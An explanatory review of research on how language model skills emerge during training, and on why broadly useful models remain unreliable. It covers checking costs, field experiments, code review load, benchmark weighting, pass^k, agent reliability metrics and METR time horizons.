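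The models' in-context accuracy above chance fell by 51% on average across nine simple tasks, compared with about 2% when the researchers altered the same number of random tokens. Exact repetition explained only part of the drop, because accuracy still fell by 38% when they left repeated phrases unchanged. The models still had the underlying skills, since after further training on 128 examples of each task, they did as well as the models trained on randomly altered text.

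The 51% figure probably overstates the effect of simply leaving out parallel phrases. Random tokens in those positions teach a model that patterns don't continue, and Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because it makes the model unlearn. The effect also shrank with model size, from about 70% in the smallest GPT-2 to 38% in the largest.

### How training finds these circuits

The first step of the induction circuit may not help predict the next token. Recording at "Taske" that the previous word was "Vorlin" helps only when "Vorlin" returns. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training can still produce this step. When the model makes an error at a later token, the training algorithm also adjusts the earlier computations that the prediction used through attention. The researchers call this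 pre-caching. When they blocked these adjustments, small transformers could not learn a task that needs a similar two-step circuit.

Training a model to predict the next token therefore also shapes the computation at each token for its effect on every later token in the passage. But this pressure is weaker for information that has no immediate use. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a board game, and could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. The model represented squares less accurately when they did not affect the next legal move.

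Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether attention holds an ability back. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. For each ability, the researchers took the first checkpoint that had it and the one just before. They gave both the same prompt and forced selected heads in the earlier model to use the later model's attention patterns. With up to 16 heads changed, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance. On a repetition task, two of the crucial patterns were the pair described above, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies.

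The rest of the earlier model was evidently almost ready, but its heads were drawing on the wrong tokens. The probability of the correct answer also rose abruptly between the two checkpoints, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump in these cases.

Finding the right tokens gets harder as the text gets longer. In an artificial task where each answer depended on a few nearby cells in the previous row of a grid, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps once the rows were 512 cells long. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right cells, models learned the task almost immediately. This supports the idea that attention is the bottleneck, at least for simple skills in small models. The hardest task in the Pythia tests was working out who receives something in a sentence, and it is unknown whether programming or codebreaking appears in the same way.

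### The order in which skills appear

When a skill appears varies with the random seed, but the order in which skills appear may be much more regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, such as changing their case. Grammatical changes such as "run" to "running" came next, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between the orders in any two models averaged 0.81, although some models had learned from quite different data.

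The researchers call this an implicit curriculum, since nobody arranged the training text from easy to hard. They also expected the model to learn a combined task no earlier than its parts. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for instance, requires both the grammatical change and the capital letters. The expected order held in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22, the model learned the combined task before at least one of its parts, which suggests that it was not always doing the task in the two steps the researchers expected.

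The regular order in which skills appear depends on how the researchers measured it. They counted a skill as present once accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%. When they instead used a share of each model's own best score, the models' orders agreed much less. They reasonably explain that a weak model reaches most of its low maximum early without being any good at the task. But the result then concerns when skills become usable, and it may not describe how they develop before that.

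Liu and colleagues could also predict how a model's accuracy on a combined task would rise during training without testing the model on that task. They used the accuracy curves of tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way, and their predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. The predictions were much less accurate when they used only simple tasks, so knowing how well a model does the simple tasks was not enough to predict how well it would do the combined one.

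### What good prediction guarantees

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, small errors do not build up enough to make a long document incoherent when a model writes it one token at a time.

Their theorem concerns programs called distinguishers, which read some text and the next *k* tokens and decide whether to flag those tokens. A distinguisher might, for example, check whether every bracket closes. If it flags 2% of real continuations and 12% of the model's, its advantage is the difference, 0.10. Given a choice of *k*, a tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguishers' size and running time, minimising next-token loss at just two model sizes gives, with probability at least 0.9, a model against which no distinguisher within those limits has an advantage above ε. The necessary model size grows polynomially with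 *k*, 1/ε and the size of the distinguisher, and does not depend on document length.

The proof turns any detectable flaw into a way to improve the model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, multiplying the probability of the continuations it flags by e^(−α) and rescaling lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/4*k*. So if a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by ε²/4*k*, no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so few model sizes can be followed by a drop that large, and a size picked at random from a long enough list will probably not be one of them.

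Training removes flaws in grammar, brackets or arithmetic because each one raises the loss, even if nobody knows what the distinguisher checks. This is a good explanation of why abilities appear without anyone asking for them. But the increase can be tiny. If the distinguisher has an advantage of 0.10 over 100 tokens, the guaranteed improvement in loss is 0.000025 per token, so two models with almost the same loss might differ in ways that a simple program could detect.

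The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, and makes the demanding assumption that training finds the lowest possible loss for each model size. The resulting model is reasonably small but may take exponentially long to run. Cao and Vempala give the example of text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A small program can check the answer by multiplying, but computer scientists believe that no practical method can find the factors of large enough numbers.

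The guarantee also holds only on average, over text like the training data. If prompts of a certain kind make up 1% of that data, a model could fail on all of them and add at most 0.01 to any distinguisher's advantage. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts unlike anything in the data.

A model can match its training distribution perfectly and still make mistakes. If one in ten worked sums in the data contains a mistake, such a model will make mistakes at about the same rate. The model Cao and Vempala describe learns to produce correct derivations because the derivations in its training data are correct.

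### Recombining skills or retrieving text

A model could predict text well by storing what it has read. A lookup table listing how often each token followed each context in the data would have the lowest possible pretraining loss. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared Pythia models with this table. For 20% of the contexts he sampled, the model's predictions matched the table almost exactly. For the rest they differed, sometimes completely. His sample deliberately included many repeated phrases, so the 20% does not apply to text in general.

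Izzo points out that a lookup table can't explain in-context learning, since it has no entry for a new prompt. Two large Pythia models trained with different seeds resembled each other more than they resembled the table. They differed from it in similar ways, so random variation in training doesn't account for all of those differences.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at which documents a model draws on when it answers a question. The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. That is far too expensive, so they used a mathematical approximation called an influence function. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, for 40 factual questions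 and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show a method. For a question about the slope of a line through two points, they included code and textbook exercises that calculate slopes from other numbers. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, which was not generally true for the factual questions. This looks more like applying a procedure than finding a stored answer.

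Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results also allow the opposite reading. They could search only a sample of the training data, so the documents that mattered might be rare ones outside it. However, for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained steps of the worked answers, and the documents with those steps did not rank as influential. This is fairly strong evidence against the opposite reading for arithmetic, but the evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the same check found only three such steps. The study also left out the effect of post-training, and its mathematical questions covered only types of problem that the models could already solve reliably.

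Combining known methods is harder than applying one of them to new numbers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained models by rewarding success on puzzles with three or four numbers, but left out every solution built on the pattern A/B+C. The models found solutions of that form anyway. A model with 1.5 billion weights also solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% with six, though it had never trained on either size. These figures are weak evidence of reliability, because the model had 32 attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once.

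A model that has learned separate skills cannot always combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that models also need training on combined skills before they can handle longer combinations. When the researchers removed every training example that combined a particular skill with others, performance on new combinations fell. Putting back short combinations mostly restored it. Examples in a prompt are a weaker substitute for this training. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that open models usually had limited success when the prompt demonstrated two skills separately and the question needed both, partly because they failed to recognise that both were needed.

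Recombination also fails when one of the parts is missing. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised basic operations on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. This training helped little with a structure that also required an unpractised operation, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. It also brought only modest gains when the researchers described familiar kinds of problem in everyday language instead of formal notation. The new wording required no new operation, but the models had to recognise the problem in the description, as they must with most users' requests.

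## How can a model be widely useful without being dependable?

People ask LLMs for many different things, and usage logs give some idea of the mix. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues examined consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Their sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort messages by topic, giving it up to ten earlier messages as context.

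No single task dominated. Requests to edit or critique text the user supplied made up 10.6% of messages, tutoring and teaching 10.2%, translation 4.5% and computer programming 4.2%. Games and role-play made up only 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

Role-play looks far more important in the logs of OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) processed there in mid-2025. These models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so their role-play alone came to roughly a sixth of the total.

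One reason for the difference is that the ChatGPT study counts messages, while the OpenRouter study counts the tokens the model reads and writes. A chat application normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, a role-play of 100 exchanges uses about a million tokens, or 10,000 per message, while a short translation might use 500. This can't be the main reason, though, because the longest prompts on OpenRouter, often over 20,000 tokens, were for programming, and other kinds stayed comparatively short.

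ChatGPT's users are the general public, while OpenRouter's include developers whose applications may each serve many people. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players favour open-weight models because these often have fewer content restrictions. The two services' categories also differ, with OpenRouter's "roleplay" including adult content. OpenRouter classified only a small sample of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

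ChatGPT use has changed only a little since. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in 2026, though the share of messages involving images and other media had risen to 7.8% after a new image generator came out in April. The company's figures probably understate use at work, because its first-quarter update, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, leaves out business and education accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

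### Why heavy use is weak evidence of reliability

None of these figures measures how often a model did the job properly. Users choose what to give it and tend to repeat the kinds of request that worked before, so the logs contain fewer of the tasks that people have learned not to try.

Users also throw away bad answers. Suppose a model writes a usable slogan on 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks four times has a 76% chance of getting at least one usable slogan, and only has to recognise it. Failures can even raise usage figures. A user who keeps asking until they get a usable slogan needs 3.3 attempts on average from this model and 1.1 from one that succeeds 90% of the time, so the worse model accounts for three times as many messages for the same result.

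Many other outputs are nearly right, and users fix them after copying them out of the chat, so the chat logs don't include the corrections. Some errors also go unnoticed. A person who asks for a translation because they can't read the language will have trouble checking it. Chatterji and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge how satisfied users seemed, but someone who has missed a mistake may still be satisfied.

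### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. With a model, writing the prompt and checking the output take *c* minutes, and the output is right with probability *p*. If the check catches every error and the user redoes failed tasks by hand, the expected time is *c* + 30(1 − *p*) minutes. The model saves 30*p* − *c* minutes on average, so it is worth using whenever *p* is above *c*/30.

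| Prompting and checking (*c*) | Result when *p* = 0.7 | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | saves 19 minutes | 7% |
| 5 minutes | saves 16 minutes | 17% |
| 15 minutes | saves 6 minutes | 50% |
| 28 minutes | loses 7 minutes | 93% |

A model can be useful for many tasks while being dependable for few of them, because it only has to be right often enough to save more time than prompting and checking take. If a task takes thirty minutes by hand, and prompting and checking take five, even a model that fails four times in five saves a minute per task on average.

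The time it takes to check a model's output depends heavily on the task. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday present can judge a list in seconds. A codebreaker with a long message can usually recognise the right key. But to check a summary of a 60-page contract, a lawyer has to read the contract, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. A model with the same success rate on all three tasks can be worth using for the first two and a waste of time for the third.

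Real checks also miss some errors. Let *m* be the share of errors missed, and *L* the average loss from each one, converted into minutes. The expected total in minutes is now *c* + 30(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) + *L*(1 − *p*)*m*. With *c* = 5, *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.2, this is 12.2 + 0.06*L*. The saving disappears once *L* reaches about 297 minutes, or five hours. A clumsy sentence in an internal email will never do that much damage, but a wrong price in a tender easily could.

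Until the missed errors come to light, the user sees only the 12.2 minutes. That is less than the 14 minutes the task takes with perfect checking, because the user no longer redoes the work whose errors they missed. Careless checking therefore looks like higher productivity at first. (The calculation also assumes that people make no mistakes when they work by hand, which is generous to them.)

Users may misjudge even the time they can observe themselves spending. In July 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks. Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that they took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown may well have gone. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss because the developers made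 it themselves, and they knew the work well.

### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

The calculation treats *p* as known, but users often have to guess it for their task. A 2023 field experiment showed that these guesses can be badly wrong. The final version of the paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), describes an uneven boundary around what AI can do, where two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

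In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to one of two kinds of work. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, to give a baseline. They then did the main task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to prompt it.

In one half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had up to 18 tasks, which included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts for these tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders rated the answers of GPT-4 users about 30% higher if they hadn't received the training and 34% higher if they had. Consultants who had done worse on the baseline task gained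 the most.

The other 373 had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received seemed complete, but details in the interview notes changed how to read it. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply pasted in the materials.

| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
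|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often. The training seems to have increased errors further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was borderline statistically significant. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated the arguments written with GPT-4 as more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. In terms of the calculation above, using GPT-4 raised the number of errors and probably also the share that a reader would miss.

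GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might solve the brand case easily. The experiment also included only one task outside the frontier, chosen because the model failed at it, so it can't show how common such tasks were then or are now. It does show that able people working in their own field, with bonuses and promotion prospects at stake, did not reliably notice when the model gave them a wrong answer.

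### More code, the same number of reviewers

Programming, now one of the main uses of LLMs, has a formal checking stage. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the main code. Researchers can therefore study how reviewing changes when AI greatly increases the amount of code to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They met this target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

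Some of that rise may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. They conclude that the true effect lies between the two figures. The gain also varied within the company. In a simpler comparison, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

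The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company handled the increase largely by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

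The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. In their study, He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company reduced the time people spend on each check, but nobody yet knows how many more errors get through as a result.

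Sometimes one person saves time by using a model and another has to check the output. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have seen more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time. For the sender, *c* is close to zero because the developers do the checking.

A much larger study suggests that the human stages limit how much finished software comes out. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

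| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In their model of software production, each stage combines human effort with the output of the previous stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into a product. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

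Besides checking the model's work, someone has to decide what to build and when to release it. Demand may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them. Developers find these tools useful, but a 180% increase in commits is a poor measure of how much more working software people have.

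### Why one benchmark score can mislead

A company deciding whether to adopt a model can look at its benchmark scores before it has any logs of its own. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans examines how useful these scores are. He represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest, so its errors are largest in the middle of long gaps between those points.

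Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, where the longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers an average over 6 metres unsafe would accept the bridge if they used the 5-metre average but refuse it if they used the 6.8-metre one.

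In the full model, the known points fall at random with density λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the average length of the gap containing a randomly chosen task is 2/λ, because long gaps cover more of the line. The expected squared error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so it averages 1/(3λ) over the tasks users bring. A user who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the AI only if 1/(3λ) is no greater than *q*, the largest squared error at which an answer is worth having.

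Doubling the density of known points halves the expected error. The bridge's spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A better model therefore makes smaller errors, but its performance remains just as uneven.

Users gain a great deal if they can tell which answers to trust. When accepting every answer would be worth exactly nothing on average, a user who knows the expected error for each task and uses only the worthwhile answers still gets about a third of the value of perfect answers to every task. No real user knows this much. Gans also shows that learning where a model works can be slow when tasks vary in many ways, as they do in most offices.

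The bridge example exaggerates the problem in one respect. It compares the walker's experience with an average that counts each span once, but a benchmark score is an average over tasks. A benchmark would be too optimistic in this way only if it drew too many of its tasks from areas the model knows well. Users who learn to avoid the tasks that correspond to long spans will also meet fewer failures than if they chose tasks at random.

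The revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), compares the benchmark's mix of tasks with an organisation's own. The organisation does worse than the score implies when its work leans towards the tasks the model handles badly. With invented error rates for one model, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of firm A's work | Share of firm B's work |
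|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 4% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Summarising reports | 10% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Checking contracts | 40% | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **10%** | **6.7%** | **30.4%** |

Both firms see the same benchmark score, which implies a 10% error rate. The model makes fewer errors than that for firm A but is wrong almost a third of the time for firm B. A new model could raise the score by making fewer mistakes in emails and still barely help firm B.

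Gans recommends that developers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights. Firm B would then know to keep people working on contracts and use the model for the rest. It would first have to find out what work its staff do, and Gans treats the decision to do this audit as part of the problem. The benchmarks would also have to cover that work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a newsletter article on tests of AI agents, reports that all the benchmarks in one analysis covered only 56.5% of work activities. For the remaining activities, a firm would have no published error rate to put in the table.

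## What is reliable performance, and how is it measured?

Two models can both average 90% on a test of ten tasks but fail in different ways. A steady model always solves the same nine tasks and never the tenth. An erratic model has a 90% chance of solving each task, so the tasks it fails vary from run to run. Users of the steady model can find out which task it fails, do that one by hand and rely on the model for the rest, but with the erratic model they have to check everything.

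### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeating the test separates the two models. The measure *pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, while *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all *k*. If a model solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*. Averaging over the tasks gives the two scores:

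| Model | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always solves nine tasks, never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic: solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |

A high pass@8 is evidence of capability. The pass^8 score is closer to a measure of reliability, though it covers only repeated runs of the same request, not rewordings. Which score matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A codebreaker who can recognise the right key can try eight times and keep the attempt that worked. An airline whose software issues refunds has to deal with the consequences of all eight results.

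Real models are consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. METR, the evaluation organisation, runs each of its software tasks several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task was 50%, its pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts succeed) was about 33% and its pass@8 (the chance that at least one does) about 67%. A model with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but its pass^8 would be 0.4% and its pass@8 would be 99.6%.

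### Chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right, so the chance of failure grows with each step, as it does with each token of a long answer. If steps fail independently and each succeeds 99% of the time, a job of about 70 steps has roughly a 50% chance of success, as the software company TinyFish points out in *The exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*. To finish 90% of such jobs, each step would have to succeed about 99.85% of the time.

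The share of jobs completed correctly depends heavily on whether steps fail independently. In a set of ten-step jobs where 90% of all steps succeed, 35% of the jobs come out right if failures are independent. If the failures all fall in the same tenth of the jobs, 90% come out right, and if the same step fails in every job, none do.

Models can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of its mistakes finishes 70% of its 70-step jobs. An unrepaired mistake can make later steps more likely to fail, as when someone repeatedly edits a document that already contains an error. TinyFish therefore doubts that a single per-step figure exists for such a calculation.

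### Twelve metrics for agents

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy concerns agents, which are LLMs connected to tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions from the way engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and defined twelve metrics for them:

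| Dimension | Metric | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
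| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
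| | Harm severity | How serious the violations were when it did break one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is reported separately because averaging would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions in GAIA's validation set require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes a database of bookings. The study used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

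Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model had a temperature setting, which controls randomness in picking tokens, the researchers set it to zero. Results still varied, because rounding in the chips' arithmetic depends on details such as how many other requests a server is handling. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword every task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations, such as "latest census pls" at the end of a question about the population of Paris. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, and asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task.

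The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 15 models over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In both versions, accuracy climbed while overall reliability rose only a little. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's own dashboard, shows moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

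On the tracker, agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when instructions were reworded, while most lost 5% or less when tool faults were simulated. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the fault test was mild. In the preprint's code, a faulty call gets up to three retries, with recovery probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. The rewording test may have been too harsh, since any detail that GPT-4o dropped when rewording the instructions would count against the agent. Most of the best models were little affected by rewording on τ-bench, where few courses of action are possible. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

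Agents have become better calibrated, but their confidence often still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the failures. The discrimination metric measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, with 0.5 meaning chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54.

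Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. Agents tended to take similar types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

The study's limits include having only 26 customer service tasks and using a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. The same group's leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a different benchmark, CORE-Bench, after a change of scaffold.

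The researchers also found and fixed several faults in their GAIA set-up. Agents could access the correct answers in a task file or on public websites, which may have inflated accuracy. A missing software component made agents fail every task with an Excel file, and failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency.

### The corrected consistency formula

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake. For each task, let *p̂* be the share of the *K* runs that succeeded and *s*² the sample variance of the results. Princeton University's *Methodology* gave the score as 1 − *s*²/(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)), with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When all runs agree, *s*² is zero and the score is 1.

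But sample variance divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, so for pass-or-fail results *s*² equals *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *K*/(*K* − 1). If five runs include at least one success and one failure, the ratio of *s*² to *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is 1.25, and the score is about −0.25. The software replaced negative scores with 0, so four successes in five runs scored 0, the same as three in five.

The old metric therefore counted the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The results in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* fit this exactly, because every outcome score is a whole number of tasks divided by 26, from 8/26 (0.31) to 20/26 (0.77). Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which was in effect how often all of an agent's runs agreed.

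Pass^5, the share of tasks an agent solves in all five runs, is a strict but useful measure. In the τ-bench results, one agent had 80.8% accuracy and got the same result, pass or fail, in every run on 17 tasks. Another had 78.5% accuracy and did so on 13. If both attempted all 26 tasks five times, they succeeded in 105 and 102 of their 130 runs, respectively. The first agent must then have solved 14 to 17 tasks in all five runs, and the second 10 to 13. Their accuracy differs by about two percentage points, but their pass^5 differs by one to seven tasks out of 26.

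The ICML version replaces the formula with (2*p̂* − 1)². Runs that all succeed or all fail still score 1, but four successes in five now score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04. The steady model described at the start of this section would score 1, and the erratic one about 0.64 over many runs.

The corrected metric still depends on accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The ten agents with accuracy between 27% and 72% score no higher than 0.73, and the four most accurate score 0.81 to 0.87. Smaller models probably get some of their consistency score from failing the same tasks repeatedly.

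### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR measures how an agent's reliability changes with the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons describe how long the work would take a person who is new to the project, and the agent may finish much sooner.

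In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*. For February and March 2026, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR judged that AI companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

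The 50% figures are very uncertain. METR's range for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 61 hours, because the best models now solve most of its tasks, leaving few to show where they start to fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours. The range for the 80% horizon is much narrower, from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes.

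The wider the gap between the two horizons, the more gradually success falls off as tasks get longer. A model that solved every task up to a certain length and none beyond it would have identical horizons, and would be perfectly general as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define the term. In practice, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the other.

The gap would be smaller if a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). One would expect a larger gap if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for the model, so that it fails on some short tasks and succeeds on some long ones. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which also suggests this kind of variation. A model with an 80% horizon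 of 1.5 hours can therefore have a higher or lower than 80% chance of success on a particular 1.5-hour task.

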